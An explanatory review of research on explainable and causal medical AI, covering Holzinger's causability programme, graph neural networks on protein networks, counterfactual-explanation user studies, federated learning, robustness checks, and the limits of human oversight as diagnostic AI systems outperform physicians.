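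According to the *CLARUS* website, the developers built the platform for "simple, undirected, homogeneous graphs" of biological networks, and users choose from a few prepared datasets. In a homogeneous graph, all nodes have the same type. The platform therefore suits a protein network but not the graph Holzinger has in mind, which has separate nodes for images, text and genes. The abstract describes what the prototype can do but gives no measurements of whether doctors understood predictions better after using it.

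Predicting again after an edit shows how the same model responds to the changed patient data. Retraining produces a new model, whose prediction may differ for reasons unrelated to the edit. Janczak, for example, trained the same graph network ten times, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. A user who retrains once after an edit cannot tell whether the edit or the new training run changed the result.

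A new prediction from the same model is easier to interpret, but it is a counterfactual about the model. In the message-passing example, one step turned a protein's values from (2, 1) into (3, 5). If an expert deletes the neighbour with (1, 3), the step gives (2, 1) + (0, 1) = (2, 2), and the prediction may change, but the protein's measured expression stays at 2. In a living cell, removing one protein can change how actively the cell reads other genes, so that value might also have changed. The edit resembles setting X₁ to 0 and leaving X₂ at 3.

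### What would make the links causal

A structural causal model could supply the missing consequences of an edit, but a protein interaction network is not one. Its links record that proteins make contact, usually without a direction. Two proteins may bind because one activates or blocks the other, or because both belong to a larger complex. Message passing sends values both ways along the link in every case. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025) write in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* that message passing matches the spread of causal influence when the links represent causal relationships, a condition the 2021 thesis depends on.

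Learning the directions from patient data is hard. The number of possible causal graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of nodes. One causality-inspired graph network needed 16 hours on eight graphics processors for brain networks of 264 nodes, while a molecular network can have more than 20,000 genes. More computing power would not reveal the directions in every case, as the example with the hidden factor shows.

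Experiments can help because they change a cause and record the effect. PDGrapher, a method for finding combinations of drug targets, treats a protein interaction network as an approximate causal graph and assumes there are no hidden confounders. Mesinovic and colleagues report that it identified effective treatments better than earlier methods in nine cell lines exposed to chemicals. This test is more relevant than diagnostic accuracy because the cells had undergone an intervention. The result suggests that an imperfect network can help predict the effects of treatments, although it doesn't establish that any particular link is causal.

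Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, note that a scientist could in theory test a counterfactual by altering the real object to match it and checking whether its class changes. But nobody can reshape part of a patient's tumour or change the patient's age. Boge and Mosig suggest testing the steps in between instead. For lung cancer, a network could produce one heatmap for tumour tissue and another for tar deposits, and a laboratory could check chemically whether the second heatmap is right. This would test part of the explanation, but it would not show that the tar caused this patient's tumour. For that, the doctor must still rely on earlier research on smoking.

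Mesinovic and colleagues want researchers to grade their causal claims. The lowest level covers methods that are designed using causal ideas but used without making causal claims. The next level covers methods that estimate causal structure and recover known relationships. To claim a new causal relationship, researchers would need a plausible mechanism, replication in at least two independent groups of patients, and support from a natural experiment or a prospective intervention study. They would also have to show how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to explain away the result.

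As an illustration, the review scores the claim that deposits of the protein amyloid-β cause cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease. Each type of evidence gets +1, 0 or −1:

| Evidence | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible mechanism | 0.20 | +1 |
| Replication across patient groups | 0.25 | +1 |
| Natural experiments with genetic variants | 0.30 | −1 |
| Clinical trials of drugs that remove amyloid | 0.15 | −1 |
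| Robustness to hidden confounding | 0.10 | 0 |

The weighted total is 0, below the 0.6 that the review requires for a new causal claim. A graph network trained on patient data could easily learn this link, because the association is strong and appears in every major patient group.

The weights are questionable. The review describes prospective intervention studies as the gold standard but gives them half the weight of natural experiments. A claim with failed trials and full marks on everything else would score 0.70 and pass.

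Mesinovic and colleagues introduce these grades to counter what they call "causal-washing", the use of causal vocabulary without the evidence to support it. The three forms they describe are using the term "causal discovery" when measuring only associations, supporting causal claims with predictive accuracy alone, and leaving out the assumptions on which a method depends.

The review comes close to the first form. It gives ordinary graph networks a score of 0.89 for questions about association and 0.71 for questions about interventions, both on brain scan data. The 0.71 comes from testing the networks on scans from new sites. Good performance at a new site is valuable, but this test involved no interventions on the patients.

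By this standard, CLARUS can truthfully offer counterfactuals about a model's predictions. A doctor who deletes a protein from the graph and sees the predicted risk fall might easily conclude that the protein is a drug target, but the undirected graph provides no basis for that conclusion.

### What users learn from counterfactuals

Understanding the model is still useful, for example when a doctor needs to recognise a bad prediction. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactual images help with this, using a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They made the images with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The system turned an X-ray that the classifier labelled "pneumonia" into a similar one that it labelled "normal", or the reverse. The label changed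 for 94.7% of the test images because the training objective included the classifier's decision, compared with 37.8% without it.

The study took place online with 118 participants, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each participant saw one type of explanation: counterfactual images, heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, or highlighted regions from LIME, a method that approximates the model with a simpler one. Participants had to predict the AI's decision for 12 X-rays. Those who saw counterfactual images were right much more often, by 1.47 standard deviations compared with the heatmap group and 1.55 compared with the LIME group (differences above 0.8 usually count as large). They also gave better descriptions of the feature the classifier relied on, which was cloudy areas in the lungs.

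This is good evidence that counterfactual images can teach lay people how a classifier behaves. A heatmap marks where the cloudiness is, whereas the altered image shows the same lung without it. But the study did not test whether anyone learned to recognise pneumonia. The researchers chose X-rays so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants with counterfactual images still trusted the AI more than those with heatmaps, so a clear explanation may increase trust in a system whether or not the system is reliable.

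Holzinger's proposal also assumes that people benefit from asking their own questions. Kölmel and colleagues tested a version of this in a laboratory with 64 students of technical subjects. The students had 30 minutes to work out how five unnamed features, A to E, determined an outcome, although only A, B and C affected it. Everyone could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. One group had fixed search settings, another had settings that the computer changed at random, and the third used sliders to choose which features the search should change or leave out.

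| Average result | Fixed | Random | Chosen by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

Control over the settings did not improve understanding, and it made the task more tiring and frustrating. Students with sliders also rated their own understanding lower than students without them did, although the test found no significant difference. This gives some reason to doubt the System Causability Scale, which relies on users' own ratings.

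The result should not count too heavily against interactive explanations for doctors. The task was simple, all the groups did well, and the features had no meaning, so the students had no medical knowledge on which to base a hypothesis. They also steered an automatic search, whereas a CLARUS user makes a specific change and sees the result. Earlier studies of interactive explanations had conflicting results. Kölmel and colleagues suspect that some of the reported benefits came from the interactive versions giving users more information, a possibility their own experiment ruled out.

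### Counterfactuals for images and text together

With several kinds of data, a counterfactual can change the image, the text or both. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use this to work out which kind of data a prediction depends on. Their method applies to classifiers built on multimodal language models, which process images as well as text. It first searches for a similar image and text that together receive a different label. Then it puts the original image and the original text back, separately and together, and calculates

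Φ_image = v(image) − v(none)

Φ_text = v(text) − v(none)

Φ_both = v(image, text) − v(image) − v(text) + v(none)

where v is the model's score for the original label and the brackets list which originals are back in place. Suppose the score is −1 with neither original, 2 with the image, 0 with the text and 4 with both. The image then contributes 3, the text contributes 1, and the combination adds another 1.

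In one test, the researchers added a hospital marker to some chest X-rays so that a classifier would learn to associate it with abnormal findings. On X-rays without the marker, text accounted for 72% of the total contribution. On those with it, the image accounted for 78%, and the edited region largely overlapped the marker. The new method and an older one, InterSHAP, both separated the two groups perfectly, though each group contained at most ten cases. The new method's advantage is that it also locates the marker, which could help a doctor notice that a model has relied on the marker instead of the patient's history.

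Hasić and colleagues also applied the method to a commercial language model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, using 47 skin disease cases. As the written descriptions got longer, the text's average share rose from 30% to 53%. The researchers state that all these figures describe the model, not causal effects in the world.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models*, try to obtain the causal graph itself. A multimodal language model compares contrasting cases and proposes factors, such as smoking or a visible lesion. A statistical algorithm then infers which factors influence which. Where the direction of an influence remains uncertain, the language model generates a changed case, for instance the same patient as a non-smoker, with a matching report and image. The system discards cases that differ too much from the original or that change factors that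 should have stayed the same according to the current graph. It adds the remaining cases to the data and repeats the analysis.

The researchers tested the system on 200 artificial descriptions and pictures of apples and on 60 real lung cancer cases. With Gemini 2.0 as the language model, the imagined cases raised the score for correct links from 0.52 to 0.60 for the apples and from 0.38 to 0.87 for lung cancer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

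The improvement for lung cancer is large, but an imagined non-smoker adds only what the language model has already learned about smoking, not a new observation of a patient. Once the case joins the dataset, the statistical algorithm treats that knowledge as another measurement. The correct graph in this test consisted of familiar relationships between age, gender, smoking, lesions and the diagnosis, so a language model could supply them from textbooks. For a protein whose role in a disease is unknown, the model could only offer a plausible guess, which the algorithm would also treat as a measurement.

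## The 2022 programme for trustworthy medical AI

The 2022 position paper that describes counterfactuals also sets out a wider programme for making medical AI dependable enough for hospitals. Holzinger and colleagues review earlier work and recommend directions for research, but they report no experiments on patients or models. They divide the programme into three areas:

- **Complex networks:** joining molecular and clinical data in graphs, such as protein interaction networks.
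- **Causal models and counterfactuals:** working out what would happen if a doctor changed something.
- **Verification and explainability:** checking whether a model is right, and for the right reasons.

The central claim is that information fusion, the combining of data from several sources, ties these areas together. Networks would supply known relationships from which researchers could infer causal ones. Causal models would improve verification, because their counterfactuals describe the effects of interventions rather than correlations. These models would also suggest clinical studies, whose results would feed back into the AI models. Verification would find biases in the data and in the models trained on them.

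The claim is attractive but untested. The paper illustrates networks with proteins and verification with a melanoma classifier, and no example covers all three areas. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow one disease from the network through a causal model to a prediction they could check.

### Choosing a test animal with a protein network

The most detailed example concerns two proteins, AKT1 and BTK. AKT1 helps regulate metabolism and cell death, and immune cells called B cells need BTK to develop. Holzinger and colleagues searched a database of protein interactions for possible connections between the two, which produced a network of 1,862 proteins and 2,324 links. They then used a second database to mark the links relevant to arthritis, neurodegenerative diseases or cognitive disorders.

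A researcher with a hypothesis about this network would next need to test it in an animal. The mouse is the best choice of the species compared, because about 98% of the links are conserved in it, meaning that the corresponding mouse proteins also interact. Only 33% are conserved in the rabbit, and none in flies, worms or yeast. The links also vary by tissue. Between 81% and 85% occur in fat, lung, spleen and bone, but only about half occur in the heart and brain, which is a problem for anyone studying a brain disease.

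This is a sensible way to avoid a wasted experiment. But a link can be missing from a database because nobody has looked for it, so the rabbit's low figure may partly reflect a lack of research on rabbits. A conserved link also does not guarantee that a disease develops the same way in both species.

The example doesn't explain an AI prediction, because it includes no model that makes one. It also shows that such a network is far from a causal graph. Only 437 of the links have a single direction. Another 84 run both ways, which a causal graph without loops cannot have, and the remaining 1,803 (78%) have no direction.

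Even the existence of a link can be uncertain. Researchers can keep only interactions detected by several methods, but this removes many real links along with the false ones. Interactions also change between tissues and conditions. Holzinger and colleagues add that data from retracted papers can remain online for years, so a database that combines many sources may include it.

### Sharing models instead of patient data

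The paper acknowledges that combining more data about each patient also makes privacy harder to protect. Privacy rules limit what researchers can collect and use, and encoding the data to protect patients can make a model less accurate. The paper mentions privacy distillation as one remedy, in which patients choose what to disclose and the model works with that information.

Pfeifer, Chereda and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble-GNN*, a paper Holzinger co-wrote, took a different approach called federated learning. Hospitals keep their patients' data and share only what they have computed from them. The method has four steps:

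1. Each hospital uses GNN-SubNet on its own patients to find clusters in the protein interaction network.
2. It trains a small graph neural network on each cluster.
3. The hospitals exchange these trained networks.
4. For a new patient, all the networks make a prediction, and the majority decides.

The researchers tested this on gene expression data from 981 breast cancer patients. The task was to recognise luminal A, one subtype of the disease. They divided the data equally among three simulated hospitals and compared two types of graph network, the GIN and ChebNet. The scores are balanced accuracies:

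| Type of network | Test patients | One hospital's model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | From the same hospital | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GIN | A common group | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| ChebNet | From the same hospital | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| ChebNet | A common group | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Sharing improved results in every case, by one to five percentage points. With all the data in one place, the ChebNet version reached 0.90 in a separate test, so keeping the data apart seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. However, a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, also scored 0.90 without using the protein network.

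The clusters are less convincing than the predictions. With all the data in one place, the GIN version of Ensemble-GNN scored 0.86, while GNN-SubNet on its own with a GIN scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. If the clusters came from a classifier that had learned almost nothing about the subtype, there is little reason to regard them as disease subnetworks, even though networks trained on them predict well.

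The simulated hospitals were also unrealistically similar, because each received a random share of the same dataset. Pfeifer and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the method can handle real differences between hospitals. They also acknowledge that federated learning does not protect against model inversion, an attack that reconstructs patient data from a trained model.

### Checking a model before doctors rely on it

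Differences between hospitals are a main concern of the programme's third area. Most machine learning assumes that new cases come from the same statistical distribution as the training data. In medicine this assumption often fails, because patients, instruments and treatments change. For example, both mammography models that Moffett and colleagues tested were much less accurate on images from outside Duke.

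Models can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to cause an error. A simple classifier shows how a change too small to see can have a large effect. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the score, adds

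10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.05.

Adversarial training counters this by including altered examples with their correct labels in the training data. Holzinger and colleagues cite work on skin cancer in which it also made heatmaps sharper and more coherent. Such heatmaps may be easier to read, but they can still highlight something with no medical meaning, such as the planted square in the tissue images.

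A model can also be wrong without being attacked or moved to another hospital. The paper's example is a pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data, but only because hospitals treated these patients more intensively. Using the model to decide who needed less care would have led to deaths.

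Holzinger and colleagues say that physicians can easily recognise such a mistake from experience. This is true if physicians see a readable rule about asthma, but a black box that uses thousands of gene measurements gives them no such rule, and few doctors have clinical experience of most of the genes.

For models that predict the effects of treatment, the paper recommends three checks from earlier work by Prosperi and colleagues. The first is a target trial, in which researchers use existing records to imitate a randomised study. They define who is eligible, which treatments to compare and when follow-up begins, then compare patients who received each treatment. For the pneumonia model, they could compare asthma patients who received intensive care with similar patients who did not. The result will be misleading if doctors chose the treatment for reasons missing from the records.

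Transportability concerns whether a causal effect measured in one population also applies to another. In a simple case, the calculation is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

where x is the treatment, y is the outcome, z is a characteristic such as age group, and the asterisk marks the new population. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in younger patients and by 5 in older ones. In a trial with equal numbers of both, the average benefit is 12.5 points. At a hospital where only 20% of patients are younger, it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. This assumes that the drug works equally well within each age group in both places.

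Prediction invariance is meant for exploratory work, when the causal structure is unknown. Researchers look for models whose accuracy stays the same in different settings, because the true causal model should be among them. The asthma rule would probably fail this check at a hospital that treated asthma patients like everyone else. However, a stable model is not necessarily causal. Yellow fingers might predict lung cancer equally well everywhere because smoking causes both, but cleaning them would not prevent cancer.

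### Who should make the final judgement

Holzinger and colleagues want a person to decide whether a model is robust enough, because the checks depend on judgements that software cannot fully automate, such as whether a particular attack is likely in practice or whether better data collection could remove a bias. They acknowledge that people make mistakes but consider them reliable when given clear measures of a model's robustness. They also want models to give an uncertainty estimate for each patient, and they describe systems in which doctors can both request explanations and correct them.

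None of this shows how well doctors catch an AI's errors. According to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a 2026 review, human oversight in hospitals most often means that radiologists review and edit the AI's output before it enters the patient's record. Experts at a 2025 workshop at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, discussed the danger that, in such arrangements, agreeing with the AI can be much easier than preparing a well-founded objection. The pneumonia X-ray experiment by Mertes and colleagues gives this concern some support, because its mostly lay participants trusted an unreliable AI more when its explanations were clearer.

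*Machine learning-driven cancer diagnostics with improved robustness and interpretability*, another 2026 review, concludes that it is still unclear how best to design the interaction between doctors and AI. It calls for prospective clinical studies of whether interpretability improves diagnosis. Until a given system has been studied this way, having a doctor approve each result makes someone responsible for it but does not guarantee that the doctor will notice errors.

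Oversight also becomes harder when the AI is better at the task than the person checking it. The 2022 paper states that AI "cannot yet beat human specialists", but this generalisation was already doubtful, since the paper's abstract says that AI had outperformed people at certain tasks.

Newer results make it even more doubtful. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), MAI-DxO uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to decide what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the answers arrive.

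MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also reports that the system scored 80% and physicians 47% on more typical emergency cases.

The physicians were generalists working alone, so the study does not directly contradict the claim about specialists. A hospital would normally refer many of the hardest cases to a specialist or a team. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists because they are closer to everyday practice, and the AI also did far better than they did on these. However, all the cases were simulated, and the study did not measure whether patients would recover better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical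 Center in Boston.

Harvard Medical School's *LLM outperformed physicians on clinical tasks* describes a 2026 study in which a language model did better than physicians on both published cases and data from a real emergency room. Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, identifies the model as OpenAI's o1-preview. That model dates from 2024, so current models are probably stronger.

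These results also complicate the division of labour that Holzinger and colleagues recommend, in which AI handles straightforward cases and specialists concentrate on complex ones. MAI-DxO's lead over generalists was 47 percentage points on the hardest cases and 33 on the typical ones. A generalist would therefore gain most from the AI's opinion on the hardest cases, where he or she is least able to check it.

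Holzinger's position has become more cautious. In 2022, he and his colleagues said it was absolutely necessary for human experts to be able to verify medical AI. In the 2025 editorial *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, he and his co-authors accepted that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, because large neural networks and generative AI have become too complex for people to understand fully. They still maintained that well-chosen human interventions and trustworthy design can preserve safety and accountability.

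Holzinger's more recent work still addresses how people and AI can work together. *Integrating AI into clinical practice* (Plass, Holzinger and colleagues, 2026) covers the design requirements for AI in gene sequencing. He has also broadened his agenda beyond medicine. *Research Frontiers in Machine Learning & Knowledge Extraction* (Holzinger, Longo and colleagues) sets out ten connected areas of research for AI as a whole.

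### General multimodal models and graph networks

Many of the most capable AI systems are now general models that accept both text and images, which raises the question of whether medicine still needs graph neural networks to combine data. Graph networks were never the standard method. In *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues (2026) describe three classical approaches. Early fusion combines the inputs, intermediate fusion combines the representations computed from them, and late fusion combines separate predictions. Nawaz and colleagues list graph networks among the newer methods, along with models pretrained on images and text, and foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks.

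General models have a clear practical advantage for images and text because they can already process both. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reports a *Nature Medicine* study in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical AI tools. But the study did not compare them with graph networks, so it does not show which is better at combining scans, records and gene measurements.

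For molecular data, the case for graphs is stronger. Most large general models are transformers, which update each item, such as a word or a gene, with a step called attention:

hᵢ′ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the list of values for item j, W is a learned matrix, and αᵢⱼ is a weight that determines how much item j influences item i. This resembles message passing, except that the sum can include every item instead of only known neighbours, so the model has to learn from the data which genes belong together. *Multi‐omics–driven precision medicine*, a 2026 review, warns that standard attention can miss gene relationships biologists already know unless researchers guide it.

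Researchers can guide the transformer by setting αᵢⱼ to 0 wherever a protein interaction network has no link between i and j. The transformer then works much like a graph network, so researchers need not choose strictly between the two. The known links may not make it more accurate, though, because random networks have often done as well as real ones.

General models are opaque, which is the problem that led Holzinger to propose causability. *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models*, a 2026 review of cancer research, describes the opacity of transformers and foundation models as arguably the greatest barrier to their wide use in clinics.

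But these models can also answer a doctor's "what if" question in ordinary language, which is closer to the dialogue Holzinger proposed in 2021 than editing a protein network is. The 2022 paper describes language as the main channel of explanation but warns that text generators can invent facts, so it calls for models that identify the data behind each statement. A doctor could then check a summary against the patient's record, but would have no such record for checking a model's explanation of its own reasoning.
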